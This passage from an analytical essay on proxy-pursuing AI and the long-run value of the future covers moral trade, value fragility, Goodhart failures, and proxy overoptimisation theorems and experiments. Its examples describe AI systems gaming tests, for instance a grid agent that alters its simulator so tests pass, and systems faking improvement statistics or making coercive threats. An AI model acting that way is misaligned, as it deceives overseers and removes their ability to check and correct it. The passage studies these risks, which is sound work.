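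The exception Moorhouse and MacAskill allow is joint counting with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. On such a view, a future can contain a good deal of suffering and still be mostly great. But the verdict can change abruptly. In the last row, the 1% world drops from near the ceiling to the floor as b falls from 0 to −0.1, passing zero at a b of about −0.01. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which millions of galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of bad. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn that future from no better than extinction into a mostly-great one, which they find hard to believe.

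The exception has trouble with very bad futures too. If it sets no limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of disaster can outweigh almost anything. In the paper's illustrative table, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on a view of this kind, so a one-in-10,000 chance of that future cancels out a near-certainty of the best one. Such a view may favour extinction. If there is a limit, making an already terrible world worse lowers its value very little. The view could then recommend a 50–50 gamble between vastly more misery and just enough good to make up for the misery already there.

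### Objections to the argument

A reviewer of the series objected to another of its models, which multiplies several factors that each lie between 0 and 1. No such product can be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. The reviewer thought these were easy to imagine, since humanity might spread suffering wildlife through space, ignore the interests of digital minds, or punish wrongdoers excessively. The criticism of that model is fair, although the essay includes negative futures elsewhere. MacAskill says the series is generally about making good futures better, not about avoiding ones worse than nothing. That is a large omission for anyone applying the series to Christiano's scenario, where nobody is deliberately steering most of the resources away from harm.

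MacAskill raises a different objection himself. Even classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, might in practice gain less and less from extra resources. The most important thing they could do may be to search for a way to create infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with whoever is running our universe if it is a simulation. They would try the most promising approaches first, so a small share of the cosmos could be enough to achieve much of what they want.

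He replies that a future devoted to such projects would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual. This shows that the goal is narrow, but not that people need most of the galaxies to reach it. He also replies that if infinite value is possible, utilitarians may still want to produce as much of it as they can, in which case the returns might not diminish. This second reply bears more directly on a 1% share, but he leaves the question for further work. The possibility of infinite value is one of the few ways 1% could be nearly enough even for people who start from a linear view.

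Someone who can't choose between these views could average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill try an equal split between one linear view and two bounded ones, which gives common-sense utopia about 0.53. The same split gives the 1% world about 0.67 if the proxy-run share is empty, which would make it mostly great. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, people should then have given the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about things of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd. They think fairer methods give linear views more influence over choices between futures that are better than extinction, though they don't want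 to draw strong conclusions. If they are right, 0.67 is too high for the 1% world.

### How far trade could stretch a small share

A collector who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them despite owning only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of the coins' current owners would rather have the money. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this example to introduce moral trade, in which people make a deal because they think it will improve the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better.

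The possible gains are much larger when people are dividing up galaxies. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and another holds total utilitarianism, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take all the other galaxies. Each would get very nearly the best future it could imagine, even if one group started out much smaller than the other. The first group would give up almost nothing it cares about because, on its view, resources beyond one galaxy add little value.

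People can also gain from trade when they want resources in different places or at different times. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Very capable AI might help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

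Two sides with linear views have much less to gain from compromise. Suppose each controls half the galaxies and sees no value in what the other would do with its half, so each gets 0.5 of the best attainable value by its own standard. A hybrid use of all the galaxies improves on this only if it achieves more than 0.5 by both standards. If each side's ideal is very specific, almost no hybrid will do that. A hybrid worth 0.1 by both standards would leave both sides worse off than keeping their own halves.

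Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, have little to trade. Either might gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

People with linear preferences would therefore depend heavily on what they controlled before trading began. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among these people as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up one in a hundred of the people competing for galaxies without limit. Some of the others might want more galaxies just to own them, or more shrines to themselves.

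Threats could destroy the gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. On a view that weighs bad things heavily or counts them separately, most of the future's value could disappear even if people used only a small fraction of resources to carry out threats.

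If threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is likely only on a bounded view that counts good and bad jointly and doesn't weigh bad very heavily. If people could prevent such threats, trade might be enough for a mostly-great future on the other bounded views too, but probably not on linear ones. These judgements are tentative because Forethought says it hasn't looked into threats closely and there is very little public writing on them, partly because people fear that discussing threats makes them more likely.

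### Bargaining with systems that pursue proxies

In Christiano's scenario, people would have to bargain with AI systems as well as with each other. Bargaining could be easy where a system's proxy has a natural limit. Reported crime can't fall below zero, so a police system that has reached zero might give up distant galaxies without doing worse on its target, unless it kept them as insurance against future complaints. Profit has no such limit, so a system that maximises it is in much the same position as a second linear view, and people would gain little by pooling resources with it.

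Trade looks more promising as a way of reducing suffering. Forethought notes that if treating digital minds well takes few resources, a minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. Suppose b is −0.1 because the AI systems mistreat the minds that work for them, and decent treatment would raise b to 0 but use 0.1% of the resources in the proxy-run share. People could supply all of those resources and still keep about nine-tenths of their own 1%. On a linear view, the total would rise from −0.089 to about 0.009, so the future would go from worse than extinction to slightly better than extinction.

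A deal like that needs someone on the other side who can make a commitment and keep it, but Part I describes millions of systems pursuing simple goals, with nobody in charge of them all. People would also need to check that they were getting what had been agreed to, and by this stage they have largely lost the ability to check. For example, they might make a deal for better treatment of digital minds and receive statistics that show an improvement when the treatment hasn't improved.

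Threats are easier to make than good bargains because they work on anyone who believes them. A system trained by trial and error could learn that threatening what people care about gets results, much as the police department in Christiano's example comes to coerce residents. People who want strange things can at least explain what they want and keep a promise. There is less reason to expect that of systems trained on proxies, so trade adds little to the value of a 1% share.

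### What the proxy-run share might be worth in itself

If people can't buy improvements, the value of the proxy-run share depends on what the AI systems happen to put in it. Some of that might be good by accident. Forethought lists several things that may be valuable in themselves and that almost any ambitious goal requires, including knowledge and feats of engineering. A system that maximised profit across many galaxies would need plenty of both. But someone who wants a thing only as a means usually produces less of it than someone who wants it for its own sake. For example, a person who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a person who wants to own as many as possible. On views that value knowledge or engineering, b could therefore be above 0, but probably well below 1.

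The AI systems might also have experiences. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that systems with arbitrary goals, such as maximising PepsiCo's profit, could still be conscious and take satisfaction in achieving those goals. The post suggests that people who see almost no value in such futures are often picturing the stereotypical "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

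The PepsiCo example comes from Christiano, who asked in 2018 when it would be morally good to let an unaligned AI have the universe. He thought people were too quick to compare AI systems with children, whose parents can be glad to see them flourish in unexpected ways. Comparing AI systems with corporations seemed just as accurate to him. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted descendant of profit, and he saw no obvious reason to be happy about that. The example predates *What failure looks like* by a year, and it already comes close to describing the share of the cosmos that AI systems pursuing proxies would run.

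Christiano distinguished between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose goals are worth achieving. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still do nothing worthwhile with a galaxy. He thought the worth of an AI's goals mattered much more for the long-run future, because those goals determine what happens to all the resources it controls. In the discussion that followed, he doubted that large numbers of good experiences would arise as a side effect, since nobody would be trying to produce them.

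This disagreement is partly about ethics and partly about what the AI systems would build. If it is good for any conscious being to get what it wants, and the systems create huge numbers of such beings, b could be substantial. If only certain experiences are valuable, a mind that enjoys rising profits adds value only while such minds are useful to the systems. Machinery without any experiences might do the job more efficiently, in which case b would be close to 0.

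Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would estimate that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building it. He added that more thought could take this down to 0% or up to more than 90%. If b is 0.25, the 1% world would be worth about 0.26 on a linear view, with nearly all of that value coming from the proxy-run share.

That guess covers unaligned AI in general, and his clearest reasons for optimism concern systems very unlike a profit maximiser. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI, so a good successor must be worth more than 90% of what aligned AI would achieve. His main candidate was a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of Earth, in much the way ours did. He thought we might owe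 its members the sort of consideration we would owe aliens, and that they might well care about similar things to us. A system trained to raise profit or reported satisfaction has no such history, but its proxy began as an attempt to measure something people wanted, which gives it a connection with human values that an arbitrary goal lacks.

People could find it very hard to learn what b is. Christiano worried that companies would soon be able to build AI systems that were extremely good at seeming to deserve sympathy, whether or not they deserved it. A society run on proxies could also come to optimize for how contented its AI systems appear.

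The proxy-run share could also be worse than empty if it contained suffering. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and signs of it are common among animals. Writers who study the risk of vast suffering argue that an AI system might build workers that feel something like pain if that were the most efficient way to direct them. A system that pursued only profit would have no reason to avoid this. Nobody knows how simple a program can be and still suffer, so the amount of suffering could be enormous or zero.

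The value of b depends partly on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given our uncertainty about ethics, bad things like suffering should get around 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things like happiness. Suppose 10% of the proxy-run share supports experiences as good as any that resources can buy, and 3% supports equally intense suffering. If the two have equal weight, b is 0.07 and the 1% world is worth about 0.08 on a linear view. If suffering has 4 times the weight, b is −0.02 and the total is about −0.01. At 10 times, b is −0.2 and the total is about −0.19. So people who agree about everything the AI systems do with their 99% could still disagree about whether this future is better than extinction.

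## Whether an approximate goal gives approximate value

A system that maximises reported satisfaction has a goal much closer to a good life than a paperclip maximiser does. If a nearly right goal produced a nearly right world, as it seems natural to expect, then b (the value per unit of the proxy-run share) would be well above 0.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) against expecting an approximate goal to give approximate value. He imagined minds that had all but one part of human values. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of helping a friend, but not the friend, would be satisfied by the feeling alone. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about experience might fill the universe with science that nobody was there to enjoy, although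 he wasn't sure such a mind was possible.

He expected so much loss because, like Christiano, he didn't think good things would arise as a side effect. If whatever controls the future doesn't value novelty, novelty will appear only where it happens to be useful for something else.

Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be ruinous, not that all would be. The essay gives no way to tell which omissions would be ruinous, and he wrote that a proper defence would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. His imagined minds explain the claim well, but they are weak evidence about how much value a real omission would lose. Still, reported satisfaction has much the same gap as the mind that settles for the feeling of friendship, since people can say they are satisfied when they have little to be satisfied about.

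Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She doubted that even the slightest gap between a description of the good and the real thing would lose everything. She also thought the answer depended on how AI systems gain influence. If they gradually become a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify them, the outcome depends on how strongly their flawed goals push the world off course and how quickly people can correct it. In Part I of Christiano's post, people eventually can't correct it quickly enough.

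People who share Grace's doubts often point to computer-generated faces. Nobody can write down everything that makes a face look right, but machine learning systems produce convincing faces without leaving out features such as the nose. Perhaps they could learn human values equally well. The usual answer is that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that a face detector scores highest, which may look nothing like a face. Similarly, a system that imitates ordinary good policing has an easier task than one that searches for the lowest possible number of complaints.

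It is also unclear what would count as a small error. Two goals can sound alike but lead to very different worlds. In an economy of companies run by AI, two outcomes are close if they are about equally profitable, so a company might treat a loyal customer and an addicted one as nearly the same result. Human values could survive some kinds of small error but not others, so it helps to look at models that specify the error.

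### When the parts of value multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They score several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. A world of free clones would therefore get a low overall score if diversity matters, however happy the clones are.

With five independent factors, and every score between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average value is

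$$E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03.$$

In this model, a future at the 75th percentile, better than three-quarters of the alternatives, is worth only about 0.034. The future at the 99.9th percentile, which is treated as the best feasible one, is worth about 0.48. The 75th-percentile future therefore has about 7% of the best feasible value.

They compare this with individual lives. Someone can have good health in most respects, close friends and plenty of money, and still be far from the best life available because of severe depression or chronic pain.

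Multiplying the five scores makes a future with four perfect scores and one of 0.01 worth 0.01, whereas averaging them would make it worth about 0.8. So the model doesn't independently support Yudkowsky's view, because someone who thinks that a lot of happiness can make up for a lack of diversity will reject the assumption that the scores should be multiplied.

The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, and the 75th percentile would be about 0.24. A society that is good at noticing its mistakes might well do better on all five. But systems that pursue proxies could make some factors fall as others rise, by taking resources from whatever nobody measures.

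In this model, the loss is small only if every factor has a high score. If all five scores are equal, each must be about 0.87 for the product to reach 0.5. At 0.8 each, the future is worth only 0.33.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect the unmeasured parts of value to do badly. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. An AI system receives a proxy that covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. In symbols, the system chooses a state of the world s to maximise

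$$\tilde U(s_1,\dots,s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i,$$

where Ũ is the proxy, C measures the use of resources, and bᵢ is the minimum for attribute i (it has nothing to do with the b for the proxy-run share). Raising any attribute uses more resources.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. The proof is short. If some missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. This holds even if the proxy doesn't penalize the missing attributes, because the resources they use can go to attributes in the proxy.

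Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with an online content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the wellbeing of the community, and value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy covers, value in the simulation rises at first, levels off, and then falls.

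How far total value falls depends on how low each attribute can go. If none can go below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 units of each attribute. A system that counts only revenue and engagement would produce about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two. The total would be about 14.1, or 71% of the attainable value, because in this example revenue can make up for lost wellbeing.

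The second theorem covers cases where the minimum can be much lower. It requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the system will eventually push value below any given level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds, for example, when value and resource use each add up across attributes, every extra unit of an attribute requires at least some fixed minimum of resources, and each attribute contributes less and less value per unit of resources as there is more of it.

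### How much depends on the minimum

Suppose the true value of a society is √(xy), where x is comfort, which people can measure, and y is freedom, which they can't. An extra unit of either then adds more value when there is more of the other. Today the society divides 10 units of resources equally between them, so x, y and the society's value are all 5.

AI then triples the resources to 30. An equal split would give a value of 15, but the AI systems maximise only x. They take everything from y except a minimum that people protect, perhaps through law or custom.

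| Freedom that people protect (y) | Comfort (x) | Value | Share of the attainable 15 | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% | Worse |
| 0.5 | 29.5 | 3.8 | 26% | Worse |
| 0.86 | 29.14 | 5.0 | 33% | About the same |
| 1 | 29 | 5.4 | 36% | Better |
| 2 | 28 | 7.5 | 50% | Better |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 100% | Better |

A fairly small difference in y, from 0.5 to 1, determines whether people are better or worse off than today. Protecting one-fifteenth of the resources for freedom is enough to preserve half of the attainable value. In this example, people don't need to correct the proxy completely, but they need to keep the systems from taking the last few units.

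Further growth widens the gap between the two comparisons. If resources rise to 3,000 units and people still protect only 1 unit of freedom, value is about 55, or 11 times what it is today. But the attainable value is then 1,500, so the society reaches less than 4% of it. Hanson's comparison with the present and Christiano's comparison with what people could have had would both be accurate here, and growth would make each look more convincing.

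Using the square root is also a choice, so the next table shows how much of the attainable value remains under three assumptions about how well comfort can replace freedom.

| Share of resources left for freedom | Comfort fully replaces freedom (x + y) | Comfort partly replaces it (√(xy)) | Comfort can't replace it (the smaller of x and y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
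| 1% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 6% | 0.2% |

For a given split, each of these formulas makes value proportional to resources, so the percentages can be used as values of b on a linear view. When 1% of resources go to the missing good, b could be 1, 0.2 or 0.02, depending only on how well the measured good can replace it. Yudkowsky's imagined minds belong in the last column. People hopeful about proxies could argue that most real goods belong nearer the middle.

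A proxy can also include everything that matters but give it the wrong weight. Neth mentions this kind of error separately because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover it. In the society with 30 units, suppose the AI systems maximise x^0.6 × y^0.4 instead of weighting comfort (x) and freedom (y) equally. They would choose 18 units of comfort and 12 of freedom, for a value of 14.7, which is 98% of the best. Even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the value would be 9, or 60% of the best. The approximate goal gives approximate value here because it still gives freedom some weight, and leaving freedom out would be a much larger error than underweighting it.

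This reassurance is weaker when the goods can replace each other. If true value is 3x + 2y and the systems maximise 2x + 3y, they put everything into y and get two-thirds of the value they could have got from x. A slightly wrong weight can change the whole allocation, but the loss stays modest because the chosen good is nearly as valuable as the one given up.

### Worse than the best, or worse than today

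Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak to show that a proxy will do harm, because the harm depends on how low the attributes missing from the proxy can go. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest possible level. A proxy could make things worse even if there were a limit to how bad they could get.

In his example, value is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. The highest possible total is about 6.6. A system that maximises happiness alone removes all the beauty and reaches a total of about 4.25. A society that began with 2 units of each therefore gains a little, while one that began with 3 of each loses nearly a third of what it had.

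Neth replaces compactness with two conditions, which match the difference between missing the best future and ending up worse off than today. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state contains more than the minimum of at least one good that the proxy omits. A system that fully maximises the proxy then can't reach the best. Actual Balance is stricter. It holds if today's world has more than the minimum of some omitted good k, and

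$$u(s_0) > u(s) \quad \text{for every attainable state } s \text{ in which } k \text{ is at its minimum,}$$

where u is true value and s₀ is the world today. Maximising the proxy then ends in a world worse than the present one.

Neth also defines the two losses numerically. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best attainable state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the value of today's world minus the value of the proxy-maximising state. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 whether the society starts with 2 or 3 units of each good. The actual loss is about 1.75 if it starts with 3 units, but −0.25 if it starts with 2, which is a gain.

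Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because today's world is at least somewhat well-rounded. But "attainable" has to include whatever AI makes possible, which makes the condition much harder to meet. If people protect 1 unit of freedom in the society above, Actual Balance fails as soon as total resources exceed 26 units, because enough comfort can then make up for the lost freedom. If they protect none, it holds however rich the society becomes. In his own example, raising the limit from 20 to 100 would let happiness alone reach about 6.6, which is better than starting with 3 of each. Whether people end up worse off than today therefore depends on whether there is some unmeasured good that no amount of wealth could replace. Freedom and an accurate understanding of the world might be such goods.

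Both conditions concern the state the system eventually reaches. Neth notes that they don't specify how quickly it gets there, and a proxy may do a lot of good on the way.

### Holding on to what the proxy omits

The most direct remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to stop the system from changing anything its proxy omits. If freedom stays at 5 units, any increase in comfort is a real improvement. In the society with 30 units, comfort would rise to 25 and value to about 11.2, or three-quarters of the maximum. But people would have to protect a long list of things they haven't managed to specify.

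They could also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much people care about each attribute in the current state by its sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the value gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. At regular intervals, people put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. As long as the system wastes nothing and doesn't move too far before the next update, every step improves the world. If the system can also leave other attributes untouched, and people let it trade only between the most and least sensitive ones, the process ends at the best attainable state.

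The guarantee does not hold without the assumption about waste. A system might then destroy a great deal of freedom for a tiny gain in comfort, and switching it off at once would give people the best guarantee available.

Neth objects that anyone who could calculate these sensitivities would already know how to measure what people value, and wouldn't need a proxy. He suggests instead pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better one. People would need to know only whether life was improving or not. This strategy won't always find the best state, and the first attempt may do some damage, but it limits the loss.

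Even that is at risk in Christiano's scenario, because people lose their sense of whether things are getting worse. These remedies also require the world to change slowly enough for people to react, and the systems to let people switch them off or change their goals. Neth's strategy might work quite well early in the scenario, when officials can still notice a trick and forbid it.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

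Competition for resources is only one way a proxy can diverge from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds. The table applies them to Christiano's police department.

| Kind of failure | How the link breaks | In the police department | When the loss stays small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing lucky errors | The district with the fewest complaints is partly just lucky | Errors are small, or very large ones are rare enough |
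| Extremal | The link held under ordinary conditions and fails at extremes | Complaints follow crime from year to year, but an absence of complaints means something else | The measure stays in the range where people have checked it |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | A longer form reduces complaints and leaves crime as it was | The only ways to improve the measure also serve the goal |
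| Adversarial | Others exploit the measure for purposes of their own | Officers discourage complaints to improve their record | The others want the same thing, or can't affect the measure |

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional kind by adding normally distributed noise to the true goal. A higher score still means a better result on average, but the improvement is smaller than one would expect from the score. They regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any imperfect measure, and on its own it isn't much of a threat. For example, if a city copied its top-scoring district and luck had raised that district's score, the city would gain less than it hoped.

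Extremal failures can happen because people learned too simple a rule from too narrow a range of cases, like someone who fits a straight line to a short piece of a curve. They can also happen because the world works differently outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its old relationship with storm damage no longer holds. AI makes these failures more likely because it lets people push a measure far beyond anything they have seen.

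A causal failure can happen even to someone who understands the statistics perfectly. A teacher who changes a pupil's marks affects the measure but not the learning. A similar failure can happen without cheating. A model may predict the wind speed at a site accurately before anyone builds there, but a large number of windmills will slow the wind and make the predictions wrong.

Adversaries can exploit the error in a measure in subtle ways. Suppose a regulator favours options that score high on a measure M = G + X, where G is the true goal and X is error. Those options will also tend to have high X. Someone with a different goal can arrange for options with high X to serve that goal, so that the regulator's own choices advance it. A better-known version of adversarial failure is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward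 for dead ones.

### Rare but enormous errors

Whether random error is harmless depends on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare if the errors follow a bell curve. Some other distributions have heavy tails, which means very large errors are still uncommon but not nearly as rare.

In this example, an AI system chooses among a vast number of policies. The policies' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each policy's score is its true value plus an independent error. The table gives the average true value of policies with a given score. In one column the errors follow the same bell curve, and in the other they follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

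| Score | Average true value, bell-shaped errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If the errors in a proxy score follow a bell curve, half of any increase in the score is a real gain in value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a moderately high score is evidence of a good policy, but an extremely high score almost certainly comes from a huge error. A policy with such a score is on average no better than one chosen at random, so past a certain point, searching harder for high scores makes the chosen policy worse.

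In the heavy-tailed column, true value falls back towards that of the average policy but never below it, because the errors are independent of true value. Actual harm requires some connection between the two. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, the connection is competition for resources, and the policies that raise the score most do so by taking resources from what people value.

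Reported satisfaction could easily have heavy-tailed errors. Real improvements in people's lives might raise it by a point or two, while a system that controlled the survey could raise it to the maximum overnight. To keep the loss small, people would have to make the measure accurate on average and also limit how much a system can gain by tampering with it.

### How hard a system pushes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mathematically connects the amount of harm directly to how capable the AI system is. It studies systems with a fixed goal, such as curing a disease, that depends only on outcomes and not on how the system achieves them. Such goals let people ask for things they don't know how to do, but they also leave the system free to use methods nobody thought to exclude.

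One example is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent system would have left the grid roughly as it was.

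In the formal version, true value lies between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues compare two systems. One acts without knowing anything about the world or human preferences, and leaves things much as they are today. The other knows the world very well and pursues an arbitrary goal, and they assume it typically brings value close to zero. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between these two levels, so a catastrophe here means a world much worse than today's, not necessarily extinction.

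They then prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences the goal must contain for a very capable system to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big).$$

Here r* is what people want, r̂ is the goal they give the system, and I is the information, in bits, that the goal carries about what they want. The number ε is close to the value that an arbitrary goal would produce. D is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, and it grows as ε approaches zero. Finally, p is the highest chance a capable system would have of bringing about any one outcome if it tried. A small p raises the requirement because people would need to specify a very large number of acceptable outcomes to include one that is possible.

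For the software system, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula can also give much smaller numbers. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the lower limit is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A safe goal might need far more than that, but the example shows that the conclusion depends on acceptable outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

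It also assumes, in the main theorem, that knowing people like one outcome reveals nothing about whether they like any other. But someone who likes a city with ten good hospitals will probably like one with eleven. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups of equal value. They argue that this would help little, but their reasoning assumes that a system can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. A capable system could nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "most people are healthy and free", so 1/p would shrink towards 1. Yudkowsky and Grace disagree in much the same way about how much of human values a system could learn from examples.

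Even under the paper's own assumptions, a poor proxy can be useful if the system doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues consider a system that maximises

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy score}) - (\text{distance from harmless default behaviour}),$$

where λ sets how strongly it optimises. They prove that, however little information about human preferences people can supply, some proxy and some value of λ will do better than today's world, as long as the harmless ways of behaving aren't all equally good. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers already apply similar limits when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during further training, or stop the training early.

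The theorem shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it. Limiting optimisation enough to prevent disaster also means giving up some of what a more capable system could achieve. In Part I, whoever accepts such a limit has to compete with companies and states that don't. An AI police service could be useful for years if it stayed close to ordinary policing, but a city would have to keep it there while neighbouring cities reported better numbers.

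## Experiments on AI systems trained on proxies

Researchers can look for a safe amount of optimisation by training an AI system on a proxy and also scoring it on a better measure of the true goal, which they keep out of the training. They track how the better measure changes as they optimise the proxy harder.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at OpenAI. It studied reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Measuring the true goal would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it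 to choose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate those choices. These smaller models were the proxies.

Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from what the model would originally have written. With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. It followed the curves

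$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α sets the early gains, β sets how fast they run out, and both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

The formulas imply that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. They also show how much of the gain is lost by stopping before or after the peak. In this table, 100% is the largest gain in gold score and 0% is the score before any optimisation.

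| Distance moved | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance to the peak | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice that distance | 0% | 61% |
| Three times | −300% | −30% |

The lower rows assume that the curves continue that far. If they do, stopping much too early still keeps most of the gain, but going much too far can lose all of it and leave things worse than at the start. So an approximate proxy does give approximate value here, as long as nobody pushes it well past the peak.

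Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failures for the fall. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Bell-shaped random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because they only make the gains smaller than expected. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true reward fell more slowly, and more data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

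The gold score is zero for the model before optimisation, so a fall below zero is like Neth's actual proxy loss, and a fall from the peak is part of his ideal proxy loss. But the gold score doesn't measure value, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to extinction or the best feasible future. The curves show the shape of the gap in one closed task, but they can't be used to estimate b, the value per unit of the proxy-run share.

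Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out a second gap, between the gold model and what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human judgements in that experiment were themselves the proxy, which is much closer to Christiano's worry about videos that look fine.

### How much human judgement can buy

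Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

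Here σ is how much the answers vary in true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. When K is small, it limits the gain in true quality, so more optimisation can help. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons provide no further useful information, and more optimisation only adds the risk of over-optimising.

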